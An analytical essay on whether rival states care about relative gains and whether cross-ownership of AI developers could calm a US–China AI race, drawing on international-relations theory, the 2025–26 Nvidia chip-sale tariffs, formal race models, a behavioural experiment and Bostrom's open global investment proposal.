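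Snidal's reply added a proof meant to show that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions that concerned Grieco. This makes it harder to dismiss his central result as dependent on one model's assumptions. But the proof doesn't establish how many states a particular government regards as serious rivals, and in AI, Beijing and Washington may each regard only the other as one.

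Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but ignored other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. In Powell's two-period example, allies with no fear of invasion would ignore the gap in gains completely, but Grieco's evidence from the Tokyo Round suggests that allies do care about it.

Powell's approach could cover some of these other reasons if "attack" were defined more broadly. If B's banks and hospitals ran on A's AI, A could win a dispute over territory without firing a shot, by threatening to switch the AI off. B would again be worried about a future absolute loss, and the important question would again be how much A would lose by inflicting it.

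Status is harder to fit in. A government may want its country to be first in AI because its leaders or citizens would find second place humiliating, without fearing any future loss. That is a preference, and making war more expensive would not remove it. In the exchange, Powell discussed the value of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal both presented their work as contributing to a theory that draws on both realism and neoliberalism and pays close attention to context.

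Which kind of assumption is right affects what A and B can do. If B simply dislikes being behind, A has to offer it a more equal result, in money or prestige. If B fears what A could do with its lead, A can also reassure it by leaving B's defenses intact, and B can protect itself by making its submarines harder to find.

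## How governments have treated profitable dealings with rivals, from the 1930s to AI chip sales

In Powell's model, concern for relative gains depends on the cost of war, and in Snidal's its effect depends on the number of rivals. In the 1990s political scientists compared ideas like these with what governments had done, mostly in trade. A newer case is closer to cross-ownership. In August 2025 the United States began letting American companies sell certain AI chips to China if the government received part of the revenue.

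### Trading with a future enemy

In the late 1930s the United States supplied most of Japan's oil, even though Japan was at war with China and the US Navy had spent decades planning for a war with Japan. Washington restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940 but did not cut off the oil until the summer of 1941.

Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) examined this trade and Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War. He thought both cases suggested that relative economic gains are not very important when there are several great powers. One reason is that alliances shift, so a state is unlikely to make itself safer by trading less. If Britain had stopped buying German goods, other countries could have bought them, and Britain would have been poorer without being any safer.

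Liberman thought governments also had to consider that a cutoff can make a rival more dangerous. Without American oil, Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and that December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. A government that turned down or canceled a stake in its rival's AI might face a milder version of this problem, because the rival could see the decision as hostile.

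Britain worried about German power before 1914, but it responded by building battleships and went on trading. Its financiers even had something like a stake in German shipping. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, covered a large part of Germany's merchant fleet and expected to have to pay for ships that the Royal Navy sank. These ties prevented neither the naval race nor the war. The case shows that rivals can do profitable business for years while racing to arm, but the sums were small beside everything else the two governments were fighting over, so it is weak evidence about how a trillion-dollar holding would affect rivals.

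Countries sometimes keep trading while at war with each other. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade between them. Realist theories predict that at least one side would stop trading, so that its enemy couldn't turn the profits into military power. With only seven pairs, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Total trade figures also don't show which goods the countries sold, and a government has little to fear from selling goods that its enemy can't turn into weapons before the war ends.

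This history offers only limited reassurance about AI. Liberman's conclusion depends on there being several great powers, whereas Washington and Beijing may each see only one serious competitor. He also expected only a small gap in gains between the countries that threaten each other most. In AI the gap could be very large if one developer ended up with most of the profits. An AI that finds bugs in commercial software also needs little adaptation to find them in an enemy's networks, so a rival would not have to wait years for the military benefit.

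### Fighters, satellites and televisions

By the late 1980s many Americans were worried that Japan was catching up, even though it was an ally that hosted American troops and depended on them for its defense. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, warned that America's relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine its power.

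In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno asked whether concern about relative gains had changed American policy on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television (HDTV). The concern came up in the debate about all three, but policy reflected it only on aircraft and satellites.

The FS-X was a fighter that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would develop from the American F-16 with help from General Dynamics, which made the F-16. The Reagan administration signed the agreement in 1988. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japan would learn skills it could use to compete with American aircraft makers such as Boeing. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40 percent of the production work for American companies, and withheld some of the most sensitive software. Concern about the gap between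 Japan's gains and America's changed the terms, but the project still went ahead. This is roughly what Grieco's formula implies for a government with a moderate k, meaning one that gives moderate weight to such gaps.

The satellite dispute was about protectionism. Japan's government bought Japanese satellites to help its manufacturers catch up with their American rivals. The United States threatened sanctions under a 1988 trade law, and in June 1990 Japan agreed to let foreign companies bid for its government satellites, except research satellites.

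HDTV seemed at least as important at the time. Japan's public broadcaster had spent years developing a system, and many Americans thought that whoever made the televisions would also dominate the chips and screens inside them. Rhonda Crane, writing about the choice of a television standard, compared the linked industries to a food chain and warned that the wrong choice could harm national security. A report from the Economic Policy Institute (1989) described an effort by the Pentagon and its research agency to stop the decline of American manufacturing in semiconductors and HDTV, and called the effort unprecedented in US history. But the Bush White House disliked industrial policy and declined to build a large program around HDTV.

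Japan lost its lead in HDTV after American companies developed digital systems in the early 1990s that made its analog system obsolete. Cynthia Beltz, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Japanese and European HDTV programs as evidence that industrial planning performs poorly when success depends on consumer taste and erratic technological change. The officials who wanted to match Japan had feared a gap that closed without their help. A government could similarly overestimate how long a rival's lead in AI will last, or it could underestimate it.

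It is also hard to know what motivated the two policies that did follow the theory. Liberman complained that earlier studies had drawn exaggerated conclusions because they failed to distinguish policies meant to protect a country's security from policies meant to make it richer. In the satellite case, for example, a government that cared only about American incomes would also have wanted Japan to buy American satellites. Even the FS-X critics could have been thinking of the airliners that Boeing would fail to sell, which is an absolute loss.

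Neither government expected to fight the other, so neither fear of attack nor Powell's condition about the cost of war can explain these cases. The cases seem to be better evidence that officials care about losing industries than that they would give up income just to keep a rival poorer.

### Leads that grow

In the HDTV argument, people worried that Japan's success in televisions would lead to success in chips, and then in everything that uses chips. Nobody thought the televisions were dangerous in themselves.

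John Matthews worked out a general version of this in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (International Security, 1996). He argued that states should care most about relative gains when the gains are cumulative, meaning that an advantage today makes it easier to win the next round. If each round is separate, a country that does badly this year can do better next year, and a small gap isn't worth sacrificing much to avoid.

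In the earlier example from Powell's model, country B could safely ignore a gap of up to 24 when each side would lose 60 in a war. Suppose the gap today is 10. If it stays there, B can safely sign the deal. If it grows by half every year, it reaches 15 after one year, 22.5 after two and almost 34 after three. B would then have to object now, while the gap is still harmless, because by the third year it might be unable to do anything.

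There are good reasons to think that progress in AI could compound like this. A developer with better AI can use it to write code and run experiments for the next version. The developer can also sell more and spend the profits on chips that its rival can't afford.

But followers also have advantages. They can read the leader's papers, hire its researchers, train on its AI's answers and skip the approaches that failed. Export controls also don't fully block their access to chips. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks the training may have taken place in data centers outside China.

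One way to tell whether A's advantage compounds in Matthews's sense is to measure its lead in months. If both countries' AI doubles in some measure of ability every year and B is six months behind, A's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as B's. That ratio will be the same in ten years, although the difference between them will be about a thousand times larger. A's advantage compounds only if being ahead lets A move faster, so that its lead grows from six months to nine and then twelve.

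A steady lead could still become more dangerous if progress sped up for everyone. If ability doubled every three months, a six-month lead would make A's AI four times as capable as the other side's. So a government could be right to worry more each year about a rival whose lead, measured in months, was not growing.

B's dividends would grow with A's profits, but they could keep the gap from widening only if B could buy what its own AI program needs. If A's government won't let B buy the best chips, a billion dollars in dividends buys less computing power than it would on an open market. Export controls therefore make dividends a poorer substitute for position in the AI race, and anyone who wants to calm a rival by offering it a stake would need to consider those controls too.

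### How voters see a rival's gains

Governments also answer to citizens, who may have feelings about a foreign country's success. Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim tested this in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), a survey experiment on Americans. They described trade policies and varied whether Americans, people in the partner country or both would gain or lose.

Respondents favored policies that did the most for Americans over policies that produced the largest total gains. Some of those who saw trade as a competition between countries even preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its trading partner over one that helped both.

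Snidal's r describes this preference well. Suppose one policy gives the United States and its partner 4 each, while another gives the United States 4 and leaves its partner 4 worse off. Someone whose r is zero is indifferent between them. Someone whose r is 0.5 values the first at 2 and the second at 6.

The experiment makes the relative-gains objection more plausible as a description of politics, because a leader who signed an unequal deal with China would have to defend it to people who think like this. But respondents gave up nothing by saying they preferred that a trading partner lose, whereas voters considering cross-ownership would have to decide whether to give up a dividend to make it lose. Owning shares might also change how some voters weigh gains and losses, since a bad year for the rival's developer would hurt their own pensions.

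### A percentage of chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed with reduced performance to comply with earlier export controls. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales that August, and let Nvidia's competitor AMD resume sales of the MI308, in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

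A larger deal followed within months. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's much more powerful H200 and an AMD equivalent for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Jensen Huang, who negotiated the terms for Nvidia, later told members of Congress that Trump began at 50 percent and settled on 25 after Huang suggested 15, according to the transcript reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

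The government's 25 percent share is legally a tariff. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and the chips pass through the United States for independent testing before going to China. The law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the tariff applies to a narrow set of imported semiconductors that are not intended for use in the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share when the chips enter the country.

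The export rule that accompanies the tariff shows what Washington wanted to protect. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application for the H200 and similar chips individually, instead of presuming they will refuse it. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that making chips for China will not divert factory capacity. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, according to BigGo Finance.

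Washington was willing to sell older chips, provided that American buyers did not have to wait for theirs, but it kept the best ones at home. It seems to have cared about both revenue and its lead over rivals, since it would have had little reason to set these conditions for revenue alone and would probably have sold nothing if it cared only about its lead.

### The objections to the deal

The objections began with the 15 percent deal. Cameron quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, as saying "We shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." He and many Republicans worried that the chips would help China develop advanced AI and military systems. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released files showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s. The committee said the buyers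 included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. After Huang's testimony, the committee's top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, accused the administration of putting national security "up for sale".

These critics were making the relative-gains objection, but the deal's defenders were also concerned with America's position relative to China. Technopolis News quotes Huang as saying that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". In their view, money that Chinese companies spend at Nvidia doesn't go to its Chinese competitors. The two sides disagreed about whether the gap in AI or the gap in chips mattered more.

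Beijing seems to have agreed with Huang about the chips, and kept most of them out for that reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, says finding customers for Chinese chipmakers matters more to China than continued access to Nvidia's better chips. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first limited deliveries in August. Most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

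China's refusal is probably the best evidence for the neorealists in this episode. Chinese companies were short of computing power and wanted the chips, but their government stopped them from buying. Liberman's complaint applies here too, though, because protecting a young industry can pay off in absolute terms if the industry eventually becomes competitive. China also had reason to fear depending on a supplier whose government had banned sales in April and allowed them again in August.

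Sales rose in the autumn and then stopped. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. If the tariff applied to all of it, the US government received about $600 million. Reuters had also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

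The day before, Washington had tightened its controls with new rules that, Technopolis News reports, keep advanced American chips out of foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia still had permission to sell the H200 to China, but it had stopped shipping and Beijing was refusing most deliveries.

### A cut of sales and a share of profits

Taking a percentage of chip sales resembles holding a stake because it gives one government a financial interest in business that strengthens its rival. Huang put the Chinese market at about $100 billion a year. A quarter of that would be about $25 billion, enough that a government would notice losing it.

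The administration banned the H20 in April and allowed it in August for a fee, so the money may have influenced its decisions. But Reuters notes that the H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, either of which could have mattered more than the 25 percent.

The resemblance ends once a buyer has paid for its chips. Suppose a Chinese company buys chips worth $10 billion and the United States takes $2.5 billion. The United States gets nothing more from those chips, whether the company's AI goes on to earn $5 billion a year or $50 billion. If the United States instead owned a quarter of the AI business, it would receive $1.25 billion a year in the first case and $12.5 billion in the second.

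Suppose American intelligence considers a cyberattack that would destroy the AI. The owner of a quarter of the business could lose $12.5 billion a year. A government that took a cut of the sale already has its money, and it might be paid again when the company replaces its equipment. It would have some reason to hold back if China would stop buying American chips in response, but China was hardly buying any. A cut of sales therefore provides little of the restraint that cross-ownership is supposed to provide.

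Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, and Cameron reports that White House officials consider the proposal serious. A stake would give the government a financial interest in Nvidia's sales everywhere, including any in China, but still not in whether Chinese AI succeeds.

Selling chips also helps a rival more than buying existing shares in its developers does, because Nvidia's customers get what they need to catch up. Some of the American opposition to the chip deal would therefore not apply to a purchase of shares.

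The biggest difference is who receives the money. Washington was ahead and let its rival catch up a little in return for a fee. In the hardest case for cross-ownership, country B is behind, and its dividends are meant to give it a reason not to challenge A's lead. A leader can sell older chips and stay ahead, as Washington tried to do, but B has no similar partial concession to make if A's project is about to succeed.

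China's response is a better guide to how B might behave, because China was the country that was behind. It limited purchases of useful chips to avoid depending on the United States. A stake in an American developer would create another kind of dependence, though China could do without a dividend more easily than its AI companies could do without chips.

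## 2013 to 2021: relative position enters models of AI races

In the models of Grieco, Snidal and Powell, the danger to country B is country A's lead. An AI race adds the danger that the winner will build something it can't control, which could ruin both countries. In 2013 three researchers at the University of Oxford published a simple model of the trade-off between this danger and the fear of losing. The competitors are research teams rather than countries, but the model includes a number for how much each team minds a rival's success. If a stake in a rival's developer makes a race safer, it probably does so by lowering that number.

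### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

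A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two equally capable teams both choose 80 percent safety. Each has a 40 percent chance of succeeding and a 40 percent chance that its rival succeeds. If e is 1, a team values only its own success, so its expected payoff is 0.4. If e is 0.5, it values its rival's success half as much as its own, which adds 0.2 and raises the expected payoff to 0.6.

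Enmity also affects how much safety the teams choose. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ points. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where s is the level of safety. In return, the team accepts an extra point of risk in the races it would have won anyway, which with n teams is one race in n. The gain and the loss balance when

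s = μ/(en)

and if the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

If μ is 1.6 and enmity, e, is 1, two teams choose 80 percent safety, as in the example. If e falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and each expects a payoff of 0.75. They would choose full safety at any e up to 0.8, so a stake in a rival might make a race safe without removing most of the enmity. But if μ is only 0.4, meaning that cutting corners matters much more than skill, they choose full safety only if e is 0.2 or less.

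### When everyone can see who is ahead

Governments usually have some idea of who is ahead. Suppose A is 0.3 more capable than B, both know it, and A chooses a safety level of 0.6. B could overtake A by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning that way would be worth just under 0.3 to B. If B's e is 0.5, A's win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, to B, so B lets A win. If A were any more careful, B would overtake it. If B's e were 1, A's win would be worth nothing to B, and A could stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.3.

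B's enmity therefore limits how careful A can be. This is probably the strongest reason in the model for giving the weaker side a stake, because A can use more of its lead for safety if B is less averse to losing.

For two teams with μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every team's capability |
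|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 19% |

Information makes the race more dangerous, which is a problem for cross-ownership because shareholders expect accounts and progress reports. If swapping shares lowered e from 1 to 0.5 but also let both sides see exactly where they stood, the chance of disaster would fall only from 50 to 42 percent. But AI developers already publish a lot about what their models can do, so reports to shareholders might not add much.

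Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster too. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, an e of 1 and the same μ, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it bears less of the risk it creates by cutting corners. Snidal found that concern for relative gains had less effect as the number of states grew, but the states in his model were deciding whether to make deals and faced no shared disaster.

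### What a stake does to enmity

A team could have an enmity (e) of 1 without hating its rivals, just because the winner takes all the money. For a country, e also includes the fear of what a victorious rival might do.

Suppose B values its own victory at 1, with 0.6 for the wealth and 0.4 for freedom from A's domination. If A wins and B owns no shares, B gets neither, so its e is 1. Now suppose each country owns half of the other's developer. B gets 0.3 of the wealth value whoever wins, but gets the 0.4 for freedom only if it wins. Its own victory is then worth 0.7 and A's 0.3, or 43 percent as much, so B's e falls to 0.57. If A's values are the same, μ is 1 and nobody knows who is ahead, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to 12.5 percent.

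If security makes up 0.8 of the value of winning and wealth 0.2, the same shareholdings lower e to just 0.89, and the chance of disaster is still 44 percent. Larger holdings would lower e further, because each country would then receive more money by losing than by winning. But even if each owned all of the other's developer, e would be 0.75 and the chance of disaster 33 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology or merging projects could reduce B's fear of domination as well as its loss of income, because B would have some of the technology itself.

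"Racing to the Precipice" leaves out enmity (e) above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival winning. A government that expected to be conquered might feel this way without hating anyone, and it would be glad to see its rival's safety measures fail. A stake in the rival that lowered the government's e from 1.2 to 0.9 would at least give it a reason to want the rival's AI to work.

Much lower levels of enmity can also lead to dangerous choices. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". In the Oxford model, a team that could guarantee victory by accepting a one-in-three chance of disaster would do so if its enmity, e, were above one third.

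### Promising the profits away

A windfall clause is an advance commitment to share extreme profits from advanced AI. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum page *windfall clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it in detail, mainly as a way to spread the wealth from AI and help people who lose their jobs to it.

In their illustrative version, a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would give away about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits. If everyone on Earth got an equal share of that money, a country with a sixth of the world's people would receive less than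 2 percent of the company's profits. That seems far too little to change a rival government's mind about an AI race.

O'Keefe and colleagues think companies are more likely to sign while such profits are still unlikely, since the promise then costs them little. For the same reason, rival countries would probably find it easier to exchange shares before they knew which developer would win.

They also worry that a company rich enough to owe the money would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges to avoid paying. One remedy they suggest is to give those who distribute the money an ownership stake in the company.

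However, under the clause the company shares its profits but keeps control of the AI. Even if it paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss a fund that would buy voting shares in AI companies and pass the votes on to the public, though they expect company directors to resist it. Votes would come closer to addressing B's fear for its submarines, but A's government would have even more reason to refuse to share them than a company's directors would.

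### Adding the clause to the race

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this kind of promise to the Oxford model. Each firm pledges to give a share τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give money away while its rivals keep theirs.

The winner and the losers value the donated part equally, so they compete only for the rest. Let d be how bad the firms consider the donation, on the same scale as e. Enmity then falls to

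e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The paper's main example has two firms that will learn each other's capabilities, with e at 0.5 and μ at 2. By its formulas, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 percent, and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. If the firms pledge to give away the whole prize, they have nothing left to race for and choose full safety. If d is 0.4, each then expects 0.6, slightly more than without the clause.

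Firms usually have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, because a disaster would probably have destroyed the prize anyway. The clause can benefit even a firm that already knows it is ahead. Suppose competition would force the leader down to 60 percent safety, and d is again 0.4. If the firms pledge about 53 percent of the prize, the leader can choose full safety. It then gets 0.79 for certain, which is better than a 60 percent chance of getting 1.

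Bova and colleagues conclude that the promise is credible, because firms would rarely want to leave the clause during the race. But a firm that has won safely would be better off keeping all the money, which is Powell's commitment problem again. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings, and reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. That incentive doesn't guarantee that a binding promise is available, especially between states.

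They also assume that the firms can divide the prize. Suppose e is 1, d is 0.4, and 40 percent of the prize is military power that the winner can't give away. Even if the firms pledge all the rest, e falls only to 0.53.

Giving money to a rival may also be harder to accept than giving it to charity. A's government might pay for medical research but object to paying B, which could spend the money on weapons. Bova and colleagues leave international clauses and competitors other than firms to future research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* later treated the clause as a treaty that guarantees the loser a share, while Bostrom's 2025 proposal relies on ordinary shareholding.

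### Owning one AI together

If A can't hand over part of its military advantage as money, the two countries could instead jointly own one AI that serves both. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that joint ownership may be unattractive if the owners have different beliefs about the world.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the color correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet even though neither cares about the color.

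Critch and Russell prove that a robot can't match this result if the weight it gives each owner's interests never changes. When the owners' beliefs differ, the best agreement shifts priority over time toward whoever's predictions prove more accurate. If Alice and Bob could each get 22 by buying their own robots, they would turn down a shared robot that always split the cake but accept one that settled the bet.

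Two countries that can't agree on what a shared AI should do may each build their own and race, leaving less time to make either AI safe. Critch did the work mainly to help prevent such races.

The bet works only if the loser accepts the result. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing. If a country lost its bet over a powerful AI, that AI would increasingly serve its rival, and few governments would agree to that at any odds.

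The same reasoning causes a problem for shares. If B doubts that A's developer will succeed, B will trade some of its claim on the profits from success for something it considers more likely to pay. When signing, both countries would prefer this contract. But if the developer did succeed, B would have little to lose by sabotaging it.

### What later models add

These early models are deliberately simple. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes such models as static games in which firms decide once, whereas real competitors can watch each other and change course.

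In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing laboratories have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If speed has no effect on who wins, the chance drops to 12 percent, so most of the danger comes from the contest. If the laboratories agree on what share of their computing power to spend on research, it drops to 6 percent, but the work takes 69 months instead of 18. If they will accept a delay of at most 12 months, the chance is still 47 percent. These figures come from assumed scenarios, but they suggest that making victory less valuable could greatly reduce the risk.

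*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives less reason to think a stake would help. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a fixed multiple of its rival's, which is Snidal's r applied to capability instead of income. The formula doesn't include money, so a government that cared only about security in this sense would ignore the dividends from its stake, however large.

### An experiment on falling behind

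Researchers have also tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the game on which the experiment builds. Developers in the game repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is very large, the paper's formulas imply that everyone would do better with safe work if the risk of disaster is above about 33 percent. But unsafe work still tends to spread when the risk is below about 78 percent.

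In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act as a company. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and also earned more in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

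The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

Participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted safer behavior at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

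The opponent's behavior mattered more. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In one version of the full analysis, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third when both players had just chosen safely. In the other version, which left out participants' first-round choices, the increase was about a quarter and wasn't statistically significant. But among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

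Participants who were behind may simply have been following the incentives. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who took risks and still lost faced no penalty for taking them. In a real AI disaster, the loser could suffer as much as the winner.

Participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though they had no reason to fear domination. The prize and the higher earnings in each round were apparently enough to motivate them. Participants also owned no part of the other company, so the experiment doesn't test cross-ownership directly. A new version could test whether players who are behind take fewer risks when the loser receives 30 of the 100 units whenever the winner avoids a setback.

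## The 2025 proposals: open investment in AI and deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in March that rival powers could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Four months later, Bostrom proposed letting rivals buy shares in such projects. Both proposals are meant to prevent a reckless race, but they make nearly opposite assumptions about what a government would do if it expected to lose.

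### A company with foreign shareholders

In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under their host government's rules, and investors from almost anywhere can own part of those companies. He describes this as "basically the status quo", because anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. He says he is not firmly convinced that it is the best model.

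In Bostrom's fullest example, a single listed American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Foreign governments, their investment funds and their citizens can all buy shares, even if their country is a strategic rival of the United States. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The figure is an illustration, and he doesn't derive it from an estimate of what would change a rival's behavior.

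If China owned 20 percent of AGI Corp, it would receive about 16 percent of the company's pre-tax profit. American corporate tax is 21 percent, so a company that earned $1 trillion would have $790 billion left for its shareholders, and China's share would be $158 billion. Any tax on dividends would reduce that further. Bostrom acknowledges that the taxes would go mainly to the host country, and that other countries might prefer a jointly owned project for this reason.

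China would have much less than 20 percent of the votes. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the other two classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. If one share in a hundred carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one, a country that held 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes. Bostrom also suggests that the US government could offer the most powerful shares to countries that help it keep advanced chips from its rivals.

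### Protecting the shareholders from the host

The US government would be tempted to seize a company that earned this much. Bostrom therefore wants it to promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep some of its data centers and intellectual property abroad, where the government couldn't easily take them.

He also suggests fitting the American data centers with remote kill switches. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the data centers would keep running as long as enough messages arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centers down. No country could do this alone, which protects the project from blackmail, but China also couldn't protect its own investment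 unless five others agreed.

Bostrom thinks American property law would protect investors better than a treaty would. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, but Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. His main example is the McMahon Act of 1946, in which Congress cut Britain off from the atomic bomb technology it had helped develop under wartime agreements that promised full cooperation after the war. Britain then spent heavily to build its own bomb.

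The example also counts against relying on shares. Britain wanted the bomb, and dividends from the Manhattan Project would hardly have made up for losing access to it. Britain was an ally and still reacted to exclusion by starting its own program, so a rival might do the same even if its shares were well protected.

Property law is also weakest when two countries are close to war. Bostrom notes that emergency laws have allowed the United States to freeze or seize foreign assets, though often with court review or later compensation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Chinese officials would surely remember this when deciding how much to invest in an American company.

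### What Bostrom expects the shares to do

Bostrom hopes that rivals who can share in the profits and some of the control will be less resentful, less hurried and less tempted by sabotage. He also considers that shares might be unnecessary, because AI might make humanity so rich that even a tiny fraction of the wealth would satisfy everyone. Someone with ten solar systems would lack very little that the owner of a thousand galaxies had, and a little charity or foreign aid could provide the ten solar systems.

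He gives several reasons not to count on this. Governments may find such riches too fantastic to be reassuring during the race, whereas they can watch a shareholding rise in value. He also concedes that many actors have "positional preferences", which more wealth can't satisfy because they concern how one actor compares with another.

This is a large concession, because a country usually has less need for another trillion dollars as it gets richer, but its need for a working deterrent doesn't shrink in the same way. Very rapid growth could therefore increase a country's dividends while making them do less to offset its fear of losing the race.

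Bostrom similarly concedes that present levels of participation are "certainly not enough to make U.S. rivals abandon their own AGI efforts". Washington might refuse to sell its best AI abroad because of its military uses, so a foreign shareholder could collect dividends without getting the technology. He adds that a large enough gap in economic growth would probably lead to a gap in military power, even without new weapons.

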